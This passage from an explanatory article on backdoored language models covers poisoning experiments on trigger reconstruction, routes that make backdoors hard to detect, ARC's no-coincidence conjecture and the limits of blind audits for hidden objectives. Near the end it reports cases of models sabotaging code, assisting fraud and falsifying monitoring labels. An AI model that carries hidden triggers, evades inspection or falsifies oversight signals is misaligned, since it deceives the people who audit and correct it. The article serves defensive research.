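The defender trained the same base model on an equal number of labelled examples to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows results with 10,000 training triggers, averaged over three runs. Each score is the average of the percentage of triggers and the percentage of other inputs that the model classified correctly, so guessing gives 50.

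| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

For the easy rule, the attackers and defenders improved together with more examples. With ten triggers, both did no better than chance, and with 1,000, the attackers scored 68 to 83 and the defenders 67 to 79. For the hard rule, neither learned anything that applied to new lists. Llama, for instance, misbehaved on 30 percent of triggers and 30 percent of other lists.

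Cryptographers use far more than 16 secret numbers to make such a rule hard for every known algorithm. The experiment therefore shows that gradient training fails to learn the rule, but another efficient method might still learn it.

The last column also shows that the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data. To score 82, a model must misbehave on at least 64 percent of the triggers it saw in training, and an attacker who kept a list of those triggers could still use them. Kaneko counts the installation as a failure because the attacker can't produce new triggers. That matters if the defender blocks each trigger after its first use, but a sponsor who wants to influence one conference needs only one phrase that works.

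Two further experiments used ordinary text. In the first, a trigger had to contain all of k chosen phrases, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed for 95 percent accuracy, using sample sizes that rose roughly threefold at each step. The attacker needed either the same size as the defender or one step smaller. The second experiment used published backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The attackers scored 86, 79 and 90 on these, respectively, and the defenders scored 84, 80 and 88.

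### What the dichotomy leaves open

The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an incident. Without them, the lemma helps little. A rule that responds to a single secret string is easy to learn from one example, so it falls in the half of the dichotomy where reconstruction is possible. But random tests will almost never find the string, and the lemma gives no way to read it from the weights.

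Reconstruction also adds little if the misbehaviour is easy to recognise, because the defender can run the suspicious model in isolation and see whether it misbehaves on a given input. This works for any backdoor, including one written directly into the weights. A reconstructed rule would be more useful when a single answer doesn't reveal the problem, as with a timetable that slightly favours a sponsor. The impossibility result is therefore the more informative half of the dichotomy, since it limits what an attacker can install by poisoning labels.

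Kaneko tested a defender who starts without labelled triggers. This defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches for phrases likely to set off a backdoor, and then labelled inputs by running the poisoned model on them. For rules with one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed about one step more data. With 10,000 examples, some runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy at nine phrases, and most failed at ten. The search used the exact wording of the malicious reply, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

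The definition excludes several ways of installing a rule:

- choosing or editing the weights directly, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built cryptographic functions into a language model's type of network;
- tampering with the random numbers used in training, as in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues;
- designing the training inputs themselves around a secret key;
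- leaving the decision to an outside service that the model consults when it runs.

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes, and no known poisoning attack has used them to make its rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The result therefore reassures a developer who controls the training but not all the labels. It doesn't protect a client who receives finished weights from a developer they don't trust. The last exclusion matters more with AI agents, because many can contact outside services.

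### The no-coincidence conjecture

When nobody has planted a rule in the weights, an inspector has no attacker's method to copy. If the developer has kept the data and the random numbers used in training, the inspector could repeat the training, but this would only produce a second copy of the same weights, without explaining why they behave as they do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues developed their backdoor game, is betting that such explanations always exist. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were threes instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why. Eric Neyman stated this idea precisely in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

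The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose input can be worked out from their output. A random reversible circuit on 3n bits has n² layers. Each layer divides the bits into random groups of three and applies to each group a reversible operation chosen at random from the 40,320 possible ones.

The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings, each of these inputs has roughly a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^20), or about 10^(−455,000). There are fewer than 10^(70,000) ways to build a circuit of this kind, so luck alone shouldn't produce even one with the property.

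Some circuits do have it, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones, which is a short explanation that anyone can check.

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
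- For 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation does.

### Why this asks for less than a proof

This verifier may wrongly accept up to 1 percent of random circuits as having the property, whereas a proof checker must never accept a false claim.

Neyman gives an example of why the verifier needs this freedom. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating the property, so about 37 percent of such circuits have the property by luck. The verifier has to accept all of these. The only explanation available may be that the first n bits don't affect the rest, which makes the property unsurprising but doesn't prove it, because the same is true of the other 63 percent.

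If the verifier never accepted a circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which few theorists believe. A version of Neyman's argument shows why, using a circuit whose first n input bits describe a timetable. The circuit leaves its 3n-bit input unchanged if the timetable has no clashes, and flips each of the last n bits if it does. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its timetable has no clashes. The circuit therefore has the surprising property exactly when every possible timetable has a clash, and an explanation that the strict verifier accepted would be a short proof that no clash-free timetable exists.

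The conjecture's verifier does not give the conference organiser such a certificate. Circuits built from timetables are extremely rare among random circuits, so the verifier could accept all of them, whether the claims about them are true or false, and still meet the second condition. In interactive-proof terms, completeness holds for every circuit, but soundness holds only on average. Someone who designs a circuit to mislead the verifier can choose one that it wrongly accepts.

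### Arguments for and against the conjecture

The main argument for the conjecture is that mathematicians have usually found reasons for surprising patterns, even when they couldn't prove that the patterns hold. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand why, but their proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved.

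Small cases also provide some evidence. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small random circuits with the property, each had an obvious structure that explained it. A similar principle that ARC had considered earlier, for counting triangles in networks, turned out to be true, and two other researchers extended it to permanents. But ARC thought these settings were too simple to be much evidence about circuits in general.

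Some critics in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* object that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, as Gödel showed. Others argue that for many simple programs, no explanation of their behavior is shorter than the calculation itself. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, for example, there may be no explanation beyond the steps themselves.

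Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replies that the principle allows ordinary coincidences. If someone examines a thousand programs for something that happens 1 percent of the time, about ten will show it by chance. The conjecture concerns a property so improbable that chance should not produce it in any circuit. This reply answers the example of the program that stops after 100 steps. It is less convincing against Gödel's result, because the conjecture requires a single verifier to recognise every kind of structure, and any fixed method might miss some.

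Neyman acknowledges in the same discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The computer scientist Glauber De Bona also doubts it. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that is wrong about 1 percent of circuits without the property could be improved until it was wrong about any smaller fixed fraction of them, though it might then need far more time. This result brings the conjecture closer to the claim that NP equals coNP, which De Bona takes as a reason to be more doubtful.

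Nobody is likely to prove or disprove the conjecture soon. Disproving it would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which theorists have failed to prove for over fifty years. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

### An explanation that exists but that nobody can find

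Program obfuscation might seem to refute the conjecture, since someone could take a circuit with the surprising property and scramble it to hide its structure. Cryptographers are studying reversible circuits as a way to obfuscate programs. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore making many small random changes to such circuits without changing what they compute.

But a short explanation would still exist, consisting of the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the random numbers used to scramble it. The verifier could check this explanation by repeating the scrambling and comparing the results. An inspector with only the scrambled circuit, however, may have no efficient way to find it. The conjecture could therefore be true even if inspection of finished weights remained impossible in the worst case.

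The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concludes that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms in the weights. The record would serve the same purpose as the random numbers in the example above. This plan is realistic for developers, who can observe all of training, but not for a client who receives only the finished weights.

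The plan is still far from practical. According to the same overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve a prediction. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for over a year, became sceptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that explaining any interesting model requires a way to decide how much detail to devote to each part of its behaviour, and that nobody knows how to do this.

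*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on a related but easier problem. It estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. This is simple for a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and it replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this value by about 0.006.

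For a whole network, the method describes the values in each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It then uses the weights to calculate the same description for the next layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which matters for hidden rules because random sampling may never find a trigger.

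These networks were untrained, with random weights, and the mathematical guarantee holds on average over such weights. Training adds structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues used the method to train one network to imitate another, but only in a simple setting.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director considers it "very likely" that good explanations exist for everything a computer program does, but sees a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. The director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

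Even a good explanation of a model's average performance might leave out a hidden rule that affects one request in a trillion, because such a rule has almost no effect on the average. ARC hopes eventually to detect individual answers that look good but arise in an unusual way. Its 2026 overview describes this work as mostly on hold, and nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise conjecture.

### Testing inspectors with planted objectives

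Researchers can also test inspection methods directly, without a theory of explanation. In a blind audit, such as the one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and auditors try to discover it. The first group knows the right answer, which nobody does for an ordinary model, so it can judge whether the auditors found the actual objective or only a plausible one.

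Success in a blind audit shows that a method can find at least one kind of hidden objective, but it is weak evidence of how many the method would miss. A method that misses half of all hidden objectives still has a 50 percent chance of passing a single audit. If auditors found 20 out of 20, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the method misses fewer than 14 percent. To lower that bound to 1 percent, they would have to find about 300 without a miss.

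Even those figures apply only to objectives chosen in the same way as the planted ones. The organisers have to think of an objective, describe it and train the model until it clearly pursues it. If they train on labelled examples alone, Kaneko's lemma implies that an efficient algorithm can learn the objective. In that case, the audit doesn't test rules that someone wrote directly into the weights. It may also not test objectives that develop during training without anyone describing them.

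The experiment with Piccolo shows that a limited set of tests can mislead. An auditor who tried the method only on rules with up to eight phrases would have seen it succeed, and might have expected the same for ten phrases, where most runs failed. The experimenter knew how complex each rule was, but nobody knows whether an ordinary model's hidden rules, if it has any, are simpler or more complex than those in the tests.

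Participants in a blind audit usually have reason to believe that there is something to find, so they can keep looking until they find it. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is clean or the method is too weak. Case studies of real misbehaviour don't settle this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes four from July 2026, in which advanced models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. These cases show that developers' models can behave in unwanted ways, but not how many other cases auditors have missed.

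Ecologists face a similar problem when they can't count every animal in a population, so they estimate the total by comparing independent samples. If one team found eight hidden rules in a model, another found six, and four were the same, the estimate would be 8 × 6 / 4, or 12 rules, with two still unfound. But this assumes that every rule is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If neither team's methods can detect a certain kind of rule, the estimate will still be 12, however many rules of that kind the model contains.
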